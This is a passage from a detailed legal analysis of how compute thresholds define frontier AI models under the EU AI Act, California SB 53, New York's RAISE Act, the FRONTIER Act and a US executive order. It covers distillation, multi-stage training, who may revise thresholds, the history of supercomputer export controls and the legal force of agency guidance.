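Discarded runs are harder to classify than the table suggests. If a provider generates 100 samples of private data and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the provider needed them all to find the ten. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, at 3 × 10^25 operations each, and releases the best. By the same logic, all five runs count, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26. But the developer could describe the other four as experiments that only taught its staff which settings work, and count only 3 × 10^25. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which favours the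 lower figure.

Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warned that merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, would make a model's training compute harder to determine. The Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 produces one of 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. It is less clear whether "a preceding foundation model" in California's law can mean two.

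### One developer, two stages of training

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both stages, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model, although neither stage would be enough alone. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) interprets New York's nearly identical clause the same way. JD Supra's *California SB 53* also treats the count as cumulative, and advises companies to keep a catalogue of every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

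When the developer becomes subject to the law depends on its plans, because the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who "intends to use" enough compute. If the developer planned both stages from the outset, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training. If it decided on the reinforcement learning a year later, it became one only then, and a version it released in the meantime, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, would not have needed a transparency report.

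In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go to the model's attempts at tasks, and the rest goes to updating its weights. If the attempts took 3 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25 operations used in reinforcement learning, and an official decided to count only the updates, the model's total would fall from 1.1 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 and the model would no longer be covered. That decision would narrow the definition, because the attempts are part of reinforcement learning. A drafter can prevent this reading by writing that the count includes operations used to generate and score a model's attempts.

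### Two developers in succession

Company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it openly, so anyone can download the weights. Company B, which has no connection with A, trains the model further with another 5 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^26. The result seems to be a frontier model under SB 53, because the count includes both B's modifications and the original training run, whoever carried it out.

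However, the law's duties all fall on frontier developers, and A and B may not qualify, even though the law covers their model. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the model definition's technical specifications. Read literally, this excludes both companies, because A used 8 × 10^25 operations and had no plans to use more, and B used 5 × 10^25.

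The provisions on reviewing the definitions support this reading. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates so that "frontier developer" applies to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The word "themselves" implies that a company can develop a frontier model without being at the frontier. The literal reading also protects people who make small changes to existing models. If A's model had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a hobbyist fine-tuned it over a weekend, a rule that attributed A's operations to the hobbyist could make the hobbyist a frontier developer.

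Other parts of the statute support the opposite reading. The technical specifications include the rule that earlier training counts, so B arguably "used" A's operations by building on A's weights. The words "intends to use" would still have a purpose on this reading, because they cover developers whose training runs are unfinished. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", which suggests that the legislature expected every frontier model to have a frontier developer.

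The literal reading is probably stronger, because it is hard to argue that B used computing power that A had used before B was involved. But the point is open enough that B would be unwise to rely on that reading. The same gap exists in New York, where the State Senate copied both of California's definitions into the amended RAISE Act. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats a company as outside the law if it only uses or hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them, but B has done much more than that.

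*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California law, points out that the statute doesn't make clear whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model. The original developer may not know about the change, and if the weights are public, whoever made it may be anonymous.

A corporate group could also exploit the gap by having one subsidiary do the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates, but its compute test refers only to "the person". The parent might still be covered if a court held that it had initiated the training and had used the computing power through its subsidiaries.

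SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning would not have solved the problem, because it applied only to modifications of a covered model, and A's model was below 10^26. The Commission's guidelines would make B a provider, since they generally treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A drafter could close the gap in SB 53 by counting all earlier training towards the model's total and treating anyone who adds more than a stated amount, such as 10^25 operations, as a frontier developer. This would cover B but not the hobbyist. The clause would need to add affiliates' contributions together, or a corporate group could avoid it by splitting the training among its companies.

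### Distilled models

In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The practice is routine. Toner (2026) said in Senate testimony that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper option, and that academics use distillation in their research.

Suppose a teacher model is trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a student model is trained on its outputs with 4 × 10^24. The student's own training comes to 4% of SB 53's threshold. The teacher's compute doesn't seem to count, because the student does not start from the teacher's weights and its developer has not modified the teacher. If the same company trained both, the teacher makes it a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student. If it never releases the teacher, it never has to publish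 one for either model, although a large frontier developer must still send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. A separate company that bought the teacher's outputs and trained the student on them would have no duties.

An analysis in Lawfare warns that developers could bypass SB 53 in this way, by distilling a large teacher into a smaller model with frontier capabilities. It acknowledges that counting the teacher's compute would blur the line between one model and another, and that tracing would be difficult where the teacher's weights are public. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would also cover far too many models. Every general-purpose student of this teacher would start with a count of 3 × 10^26 operations, even a weak chatbot small enough to run on a phone.

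The Commission lets providers leave out the teacher's training but requires them to count the operations used to generate private training data. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and writes 3.5 trillion tokens for the student. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 7 × 10^24 operations. The student's total rises from 4 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. But if the developer published the data, it could leave out the 7 × 10^24, and the student would fall below the threshold. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but not for text it generated itself, because it knows how much compute that took.

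A different passage in the guidelines may matter more when a provider distils a student from its own teacher model. The Commission regards a provider's further development of a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. The student could therefore arguably inherit the teacher's status, regardless of the compute used to train it.

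### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, had a separate test for distilled models. A model was a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model also qualified if a developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model that met this first test and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

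The act would probably not have covered the student model in the example. Fenwick & West cite an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^25 operations cost $7 million to $10 million. At those prices, the student's 4 × 10^24 operations would cost $2.8 million to $4 million, less than the $5 million minimum. The cost of generating the teacher's outputs would not have counted toward the minimum, because the act counted only the final training run. Clark's figures are from 2024 or earlier, and if computing has become cheaper since then, the student would be further below the minimum.

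The wording had other problems. Using the teacher to grade the student's attempts would be reinforcement learning, which is arguably not a "supervised learning technique". A student as large as its teacher would also have been outside the definition. And someone would have had to decide how similar the two models' capabilities were, which raises the same difficulties as a capability test.

Before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with California's, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that lawmakers introduced the agreed amendments on 6 January 2026 and that the second chamber passed them on 11 March. The amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition. Removing the cost condition could only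 bring more models into the definition, whereas removing the distillation clause had the opposite effect.

Hochul gave a general reason in her approval message, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Matching California also addressed a worry, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, that developers would face a patchwork of state rules. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, had objected more specifically to duties on companies that build AI derived from frontier models. It feared that leading developers would stop releasing open models and that startups would lose access to them. In the same letter, it argued that compute is a poor guide to risk because small, efficient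 models already compete with the largest ones, but that is also a reason to cover capable student models.

Lapowsky reports that legislators had included the clause so that the law would apply to companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. "They just let China off the hook," one unnamed source said of the governor's draft.

The original text gives this little support. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which must have spent more than $100 million in total on the final training runs of frontier models. A company that spent $8 million on a single distilled model would have made a frontier model but had no duties, because it would have needed thirteen such models to pass $100 million. The clause would mainly have affected the big laboratories, which would have had to write a safety protocol for each distilled model that met the definition, and could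 not have released one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A legislature that wanted to cover companies like DeepSeek would have to change both the developer test and the model test, so that releasing a sufficiently capable student model made a company responsible for it. It should also set the minimum in operations rather than dollars, because falling prices would weaken a dollar minimum, as they would have weakened SB 1047's cost condition.

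## Deciding who may change the threshold

A threshold that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. Cheaper chips are letting more developers pass 10^26 operations, including some whose models are unremarkable, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But there is also a case for lowering it, because better training methods are letting developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. Legislatures have made very different choices about who should weigh these considerations.

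*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and usually knows the subject better. But a definition set by the legislature has more democratic legitimacy and can be challenged in court on fewer grounds. Many laws therefore contain a broad definition and let an agency update the details. An official who uses this power to raise a threshold narrows the definition lawfully, and usually publicly, without reinterpreting its wording.

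| Law | Who may change the figure | Procedure | Direction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Up or down | 10^25 stays, and the Commission can still designate individual models |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | President and cabinet | New or amended decree | Up or down | 10^26 stays |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | New statute, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | 10^26 stays |
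| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Regulation | Up or down | 10^26 would have stayed |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Regulation after public comment, with a 180-day delay | Up only | 10^26 stays |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency | Classified determination | Up or down | A model stays outside until the director designates it |

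### The European Union and South Korea

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, which it can extend by another three, and an objection from either stops the act. They cannot substitute their own figure. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

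The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had 10^25 in Article 51, so no change to the figure had taken effect in the Act's first two years. Leaving the figure unchanged or raising it would do less damage here than under the American laws, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would lose the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission could still designate it if it had them.

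"State of the art" is a relative standard, however. A threshold tied to the best models rises as they improve, and the models that then fall below it are no safer than before. The procedure also covers only the 10^25 figure. The Commission put the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, and the rules for counting compute, in guidelines that it can rewrite without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

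South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to the executive. Article 32 imposes safety duties when a system's cumulative training compute reaches a standard set by presidential decree, and the Enforcement Decree sets that standard at 10^26. To change it, the science ministry drafts an amendment and takes comments, the cabinet approves it, and the President issues it, all without a vote in the National Assembly.

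The test in Article 32 mentions only compute, but the government used its power over the compute standard to add two conditions in the decree. One concerns state-of-the-art technology and the other a broad impact on fundamental rights. A model must meet both conditions as well as the compute threshold, which may well explain why the government believed that no existing model qualified. A legislature that wants to delegate only the number should say that the decree may set the number of operations and nothing else.

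### California

In California, only the Legislature can change the figure. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, and to recommend whether and how to update them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and legislators do not have to act on it. The department took public comments on the definitions until the start of June 2026. As of August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, showed no report filed.

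The Department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance, in addition to the practical factors about early, simple and verifiable tests. Each definition also has a stated aim. The definition of frontier models should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative standard like the EU's. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was at the frontier in 2025 but may be well behind it by 2028. The Department could then recommend a threshold that excludes the model, even though its capabilities would be unchanged.

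An earlier draft of California's SB 53 gave the Attorney General rulemaking power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the amendments that responded to opponents' concerns. There was a reasonable case for removing it, since the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have decided both whom it covers and whom to penalise. But the Legislature did not object to delegation as such, because the same bill lets the Office of Emergency Services designate certain federal laws, regulations and guidance documents by regulation. The Legislature could have given the power over the threshold to a different agency, but it kept only the yearly advice.

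SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency change the compute figures in its definition. If the agency had made no regulation by 1 January 2027, the old figures would have remained in force until it did. Without this fallback, the definition would have referred to numbers that did not exist, and a developer could have argued that the law covered no models. The 10^26 placeholder in President Biden's executive order served the same purpose. The order gave officials more freedom, though, because the Commerce Department could replace all the technical conditions, while the California agency could change only the compute figures.

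Under SB 53, a change in federal law could also lead California to raise its threshold. The Department must align its recommendations with any definition that Congress or a federal regulator has adopted, unless doing so would conflict with the purposes of the California law. Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI law, and a federal official later raises its threshold to 10^27 by regulation. The Department would have to recommend 10^27 in its next report unless it found that figure inconsistent with the California law's purposes. If the Legislature adopted the recommendation, both laws would stop covering a model like Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26.

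The Department could argue that it should refuse because the law exists to manage catastrophic risk, and a threshold that excluded dangerous models would not serve that purpose. But it would be arguing against the federal government's stated view, and the term "the frontier" is vague enough to support either side.

The duty to align applies only to a federal law or regulation. The Department must take federal guidance into account but need not follow it. A classified threshold under an executive order is probably not even guidance in a useful sense, because the Department cannot read it. A proposal does not trigger the duty either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump gave an adviser 60 days to submit a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).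 California would have to consider aligning with that definition only if Congress enacted it and it worked as a definition of frontier models or their developers.

### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would authorize a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, to raise the threshold. Under section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute figure of 10^26 and the revenue and spending figures for the two higher tiers of developer, but the section gives no power to reduce any of them.

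To change a figure, the Under Secretary must propose a rule and invite comments, as federal agencies normally do. The new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published. The Under Secretary must also review the figures at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with its basis.

The criteria are poorly suited to a power that can change the figures in only one direction. The Under Secretary must set each figure at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to leave out the others. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures, and cheaper hardware may be a reason to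 raise the compute figure, because more harmless models will exceed it. Greater algorithmic efficiency is usually a reason to lower the compute figure.

Suppose training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate that one study estimated for language models up to 2023. After two years, a developer would need only 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match a model that had needed 10^26. If the original model presented a catastrophic risk, so would the new one. An Under Secretary who applied the criteria conscientiously at the first review would have good reason to lower the threshold to 1.6 × 10^25, but would only be allowed to keep it or raise it.

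The criteria probably don't contain a separate power to lower the figure, although they say the Under Secretary "shall set each threshold" at the best level. The paragraph that grants the authority mentions only increases, and so does the one on reviews. The criteria are easier to read as limits on when, and how far, the Under Secretary may raise the figure.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could undo a mistaken increase. Federal agencies can generally repeal their own rules, and repealing an increase would move the threshold back towards 10^26, the level Congress chose, but not below it. A developer that the repeal brought back under the law would argue that a power to "increase" the threshold does not allow any reduction, including by repeal. A sentence allowing the Under Secretary to reverse earlier increases would settle the matter.

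Raising the compute threshold would have wider effects than raising the dollar thresholds. If the Under Secretary raised the spending threshold for large developers, some companies would move to a lower tier but would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, a company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be a frontier developer. The Secretary of Commerce would also lose the power to issue emergency orders against it. The summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

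The 180-day delay is also slightly odd, because such delays usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, and raising a threshold only removes duties. The delay and the criteria together suggest that the drafters may have started with a power to raise or lower the figures, though nothing the sponsors have published confirms this. The delay is still useful because it gives Congress time to overrule an increase before it takes effect.

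The sponsors' copy, dated 22 July 2026, also has a numbering error. Section 3(f) refers to the thresholds in "subsection (l)" and "subsections (o) and (v)" of section 2, but section 2 has no such subsections, only numbered paragraphs. The letters do match the order of the definitions, since the twelfth is "frontier model", the fifteenth "large frontier developer" and the twenty-second "very large frontier developer". A court would probably correct such an obvious slip, but it is a careless one to make in the clause that gives an official power over the law's scope, and a company opposed to a new rule would point it out. The House's official print may number the definitions differently, so lawyers should cite the section from that version.

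The Under Secretary could also affect coverage indirectly. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", and section 3(d) requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for what counts as substantial. Stricter criteria would leave more operations out of the total, so here the Under Secretary could either narrow or widen coverage. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would count regardless, because the definition names them.

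#### Reasons, reactions and status

The sponsors have not publicly explained why the figures may only rise. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives their general reasons. Obernolte wanted to focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models, and Representative Scott Franklin wanted to cover only a "handful of companies" and spare startups. Allowing the figures only to rise suits these aims. A small company below the threshold could plan on staying there unless it trained a bigger model or Congress passed a new law. The Under Secretary could also keep the number of covered developers small as more models pass 10^26 operations.

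The drawback is that only Congress could respond if smaller models became dangerous, and Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Reactions to the bill were mixed but mostly concerned other provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its 2026 response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI developers, praised the auditing provisions and the narrower limits on state law but asked for improvements to the text. The one-way threshold deserved more attention than it got, because it determines how long the rest of the bill will apply to the models that matter.

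By December 2026, H.R. 9925 was unlikely to pass in its original form. It had gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees in July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and might go ahead without him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) confirmed on 4 December that Obernolte was not formally on the new version. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but ten days later *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full text had not been published, so it was not yet possible to tell whether section 3(f) had survived. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one, where Democrats will have majorities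 in both chambers.

The rewrite also matters for California. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in the areas that SB 53 covers, leaving California's definition with little effect. The new version would preserve stronger state laws. California's duty to align with federal definitions would then have real consequences, and if section 3(f) stayed unchanged, the federal figure could only match or exceed California's 10^26.

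### The classified threshold

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result in the classified cyber tests makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others. The NSA director can raise or lower the threshold at any time, without giving notice or publishing reasons.

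This is the fastest of the procedures, which is useful when hacking ability can jump from one model to the next. Developers can also ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. Participation is voluntary, and the order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence. An outsider who thought the threshold was too high would have little recourse, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

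Officials finished the accompanying framework by the beginning of August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some of its content may have leaked. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier American products and exempt lower-cost software. If that is right, officials have narrowed the order. The order's text refers to a model's cyber capabilities but not its price or nationality, so a cheap model that was very good at hacking ought to qualify.

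De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise in which the government keeps its tests secret but publishes a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. The government could update the screen as models change. De Mooy's precedent is export control, where officials have for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping their methods of assessment classified. This is a good precedent for openness, but the hardware thresholds also had a long history of going out of date.

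### The American supercomputer threshold

From the early 1990s, American officials rated computers for export by their "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1994 they raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

Congress became involved through the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Several departments could insist on a licence. The President could change the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the new level. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

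President Clinton announced increases in the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. President Bush announced another, to 190,000, in January 2002. The threshold had risen 95-fold in two and a half years, far faster than individual chips improved, partly because officials were trying to allow for ordinary servers with many processors.

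The waiting period also caused a problem. In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and boasted in its advertising that the government had classified it as a weapon. The July increase would have solved the problem, but its 180-day waiting period had not ended. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

Raising the threshold on a schedule could not fix the flaws in the measure itself. MTOPS rated one machine at a time, and by the late 1990s a buyer could link many small computers into a cluster that did the work of a restricted one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the control system ineffective, largely for this reason. MTOPS was also a theoretical rating that tracked performance on real tasks poorly as chip designs changed. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a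 different formula in 2006.

The history gives some support to the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, since the computer threshold never needed to go down. But that threshold measured hardware, and better hardware only ever made the old figure too low. With training compute, better methods can also make an old figure too high, and a power copied from export control would deal only with the effect of better hardware.

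The reports to Congress are worth imitating because they made officials justify each increase, but they did not help officials abandon a measure that had stopped working. Distillation and heavy use of compute when models answer could make training compute a poor measure, as clusters did with MTOPS, because developers could get frontier abilities from models that stay under the threshold. The Commission could respond by adding benchmarks and indicators, and California's Department of Technology could recommend a different kind of definition, but the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could only raise the threshold.

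## Establishing what legal force guidance has

When officials use a power in the statute to change a threshold, the new figure is law. Most of what they publish about a definition has a weaker legal status, but it can still determine whether anyone enforces the law against a particular developer. Readers can establish how much force a document has by asking five questions.

1. Who issued it? The enforcing body's view matters most in practice, because that body chooses which cases to bring.
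2. What power did the issuer use? If the statute tells an agency to define a term, the agency's definition may be law. If the agency only administers the statute, its definition is usually just an interpretation.
3. Whom does it bind? A document may bind the officials who apply it without binding courts or developers.
4. How can officials change it? Some changes need public comment or a legislature's consent, and others need only a new web page.
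5. May a developer rely on it? This matters if officials change their minds, or a court decides that they were wrong.

These questions are best asked about each passage separately, since a single document can restate a binding rule in one paragraph and offer an opinion in the next. *A typology of guidance and EU expectations*, a chapter from Leiden University, classifies EU guidance by the content and purpose of its provisions for a similar reason: the documents follow no standard form.

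| Document | Binds the officials who apply it? | Binds courts? | How officials change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal legislative rule | Yes | Yes, if it is within the agency's power | New rule after public comment |
| US federal interpretive rule or policy statement | Not formally, though staff usually follow it | No | New document at any time |
| Opinion of the US Office of Legal Counsel | Yes, by executive branch practice | No | New opinion, or a decision by the Attorney General or President |
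| California Attorney General's opinion | Not formally, though agencies usually follow it | No, but courts give it weight | New opinion |
| EU delegated act | Yes | Yes, unless the Court of Justice finds it invalid | New act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| European Commission guidelines | The Commission, within limits | No | New guidelines |
| Indian tax circular | Yes, until a higher court rules otherwise | No | New circular |
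| English departmental circular | Usually, unless there is good reason to depart from it | No | New circular |

### Rules and interpretations in American federal law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. To make a legislative rule, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final text with a statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule has the force of law. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain how it reads a statute or regulation, and a policy statement to explain how it intends to use its discretion, such as which cases it will pursue first. Neither requires public comment or has the force of law.

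An agency can reverse an interpretation by the same procedure it used to issue it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) concerned whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Department of Labor wrote in 1999 and 2001 that they were, in 2006 that they were not, and in 2010 that they were, each time without inviting public comment. A lower court had held that an agency must invite public comment before reversing a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the new interpretation needed no public comment because the first had needed none. It added that an agency must give fuller reasons for a change when people have seriously relied on its old position.

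From 1984 to 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), they may still give weight to an agency's view, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. A view that dates from around the time of enactment, or rests on facts within the agency's expertise, may be especially helpful.

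Statutes that give the agency discretion are an important exception. The clearest examples expressly delegate a definition. In *Loper Bright*, the justices cited a labour law that exempts certain care workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary", and a nuclear safety law about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Where Congress has used words like these, the agency chooses the definition, and the court checks that the agency has stayed within its power and reasoned properly.

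What else counts as a delegation is less clear. The justices mentioned statutes that let an agency "fill up the details" or that use flexible words like "appropriate". A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, found little guidance in the cases and statutes they cited. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that judges may now find delegations more readily or rely more on *Skidmore*, in which case agencies would lose fewer cases than the end of *Chevron* implies.

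The FRONTIER Act would require an official to write criteria for deciding which modifications are "substantial". This looks like an express delegation, so a court would probably uphold any well-reasoned criteria that fit the word. If the same official announced that "reinforcement learning" meant only the updates to a model's weights, a court would give that reading *Skidmore* weight at most.

These federal doctrines do not govern the state frontier laws, and California's own rules are stricter in one respect. A California agency generally may not issue or use a guideline of general application that interprets the law it administers unless it adopts the guideline as a formal regulation. There are exceptions, including one for guidance that gives the only legally tenable reading of the law. Lawyers call guidance that breaks this rule an "underground regulation". If a California agency issued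 a circular excluding reinforcement learning from SB 53's compute count, the circular could be void on this ground alone.

### A worked example: the small electric motor

In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for small electric motors. The statute defined them as general-purpose, single-speed motors built in a "two-digit frame number series" under a 1987 industry standard, and set no limit on their power. The frame number is a measure of size, equal to the height of the shaft in inches multiplied by 16.

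In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association, which had written the industry standard, sued, arguing that the standard classed all motors above 1 horsepower, and some slower types above 0.5 or 0.75 horsepower, as medium motors. The department replied that to qualify, a small-frame motor needed only to meet some standard rating, even one meant for medium motors. It also pointed to manufacturers' catalogues, which advertised small-frame motors of up to 3 horsepower as general-purpose.

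In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. Applying *Chevron*, the majority found that the definition did not clearly rule out the department's reading and upheld that reading as reasonable. Both sides accepted that the whole rule would fall if the more powerful motors were outside the definition, because the department had included them in its estimates of energy savings.

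*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses the case to show what *Loper Bright* changed. The statute lets the department set standards and tests for small electric motors but does not expressly let it define “small electric motor.” The department could still argue that Congress implied that power, but a court that disagreed would decide for itself whether the department or the manufacturers had the better reading.

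The department's case for *Skidmore* weight would be mixed. It would be helped by having taken comments and examined the market, but its statements had not been entirely consistent. In 2006 it said the covered frame sizes included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and in 2007 it observed that the industry standard identified small induction motors as those of up to 1 horsepower. A 1992 House committee report also referred to motors of "less than one horsepower". On the other hand, Congress had written an express horsepower range for larger motors in the same law and none for small ones, which the Fourth Circuit majority considered significant. The department could well win again, but it would have to persuade the judges that it was right.

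Manufacturers also kept asking which motors the rule covered. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) issued draft guidance in January 2014, and Power Systems Design's *DOE issues final guidance on small electric motors definitions and scope* (2014) records the final version that June. The department described the draft as an interpretation exempt from notice and comment, but still accepted comments for a month.

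The passages in the draft have different legal force:

| Passage in the draft guidance | Where it comes from | Could new guidance alone change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The standards apply from 0.25 to 3 horsepower | The 2010 rule | No |
| Equivalent motors built to metric specifications are covered | The definition in the regulations | No |
| Shaded-pole motors and two other types are not "general purpose" | The department's explanation of the 2010 rule | The interpretation could change, but new standards would need a new rule |
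| A motor with an unusually long shaft is still covered, unless the shaft limits it to a unique application | The department's interpretation | Yes |

A manufacturer that left out a long-shafted motor on the strength of the last passage would need to watch for a new version.

The same problem would arise under a federal law modelled on the May 2024 text of SB 1047, which fixed its performance test at 2024 levels. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that if the law did not authorise an agency to state the equivalent compute for each later year, developers could challenge any figure the agency published.

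### Opinions from government lawyers

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, advises the President and federal agencies on what the law means. Agencies treat its opinions as controlling. If it concluded that a frontier AI law excluded some class of model, that opinion would in practice bind the Commerce Department, even if the department's own staff disagreed. Courts need not follow the office's opinions. Companies cannot request them, and the office does not publish all of them.

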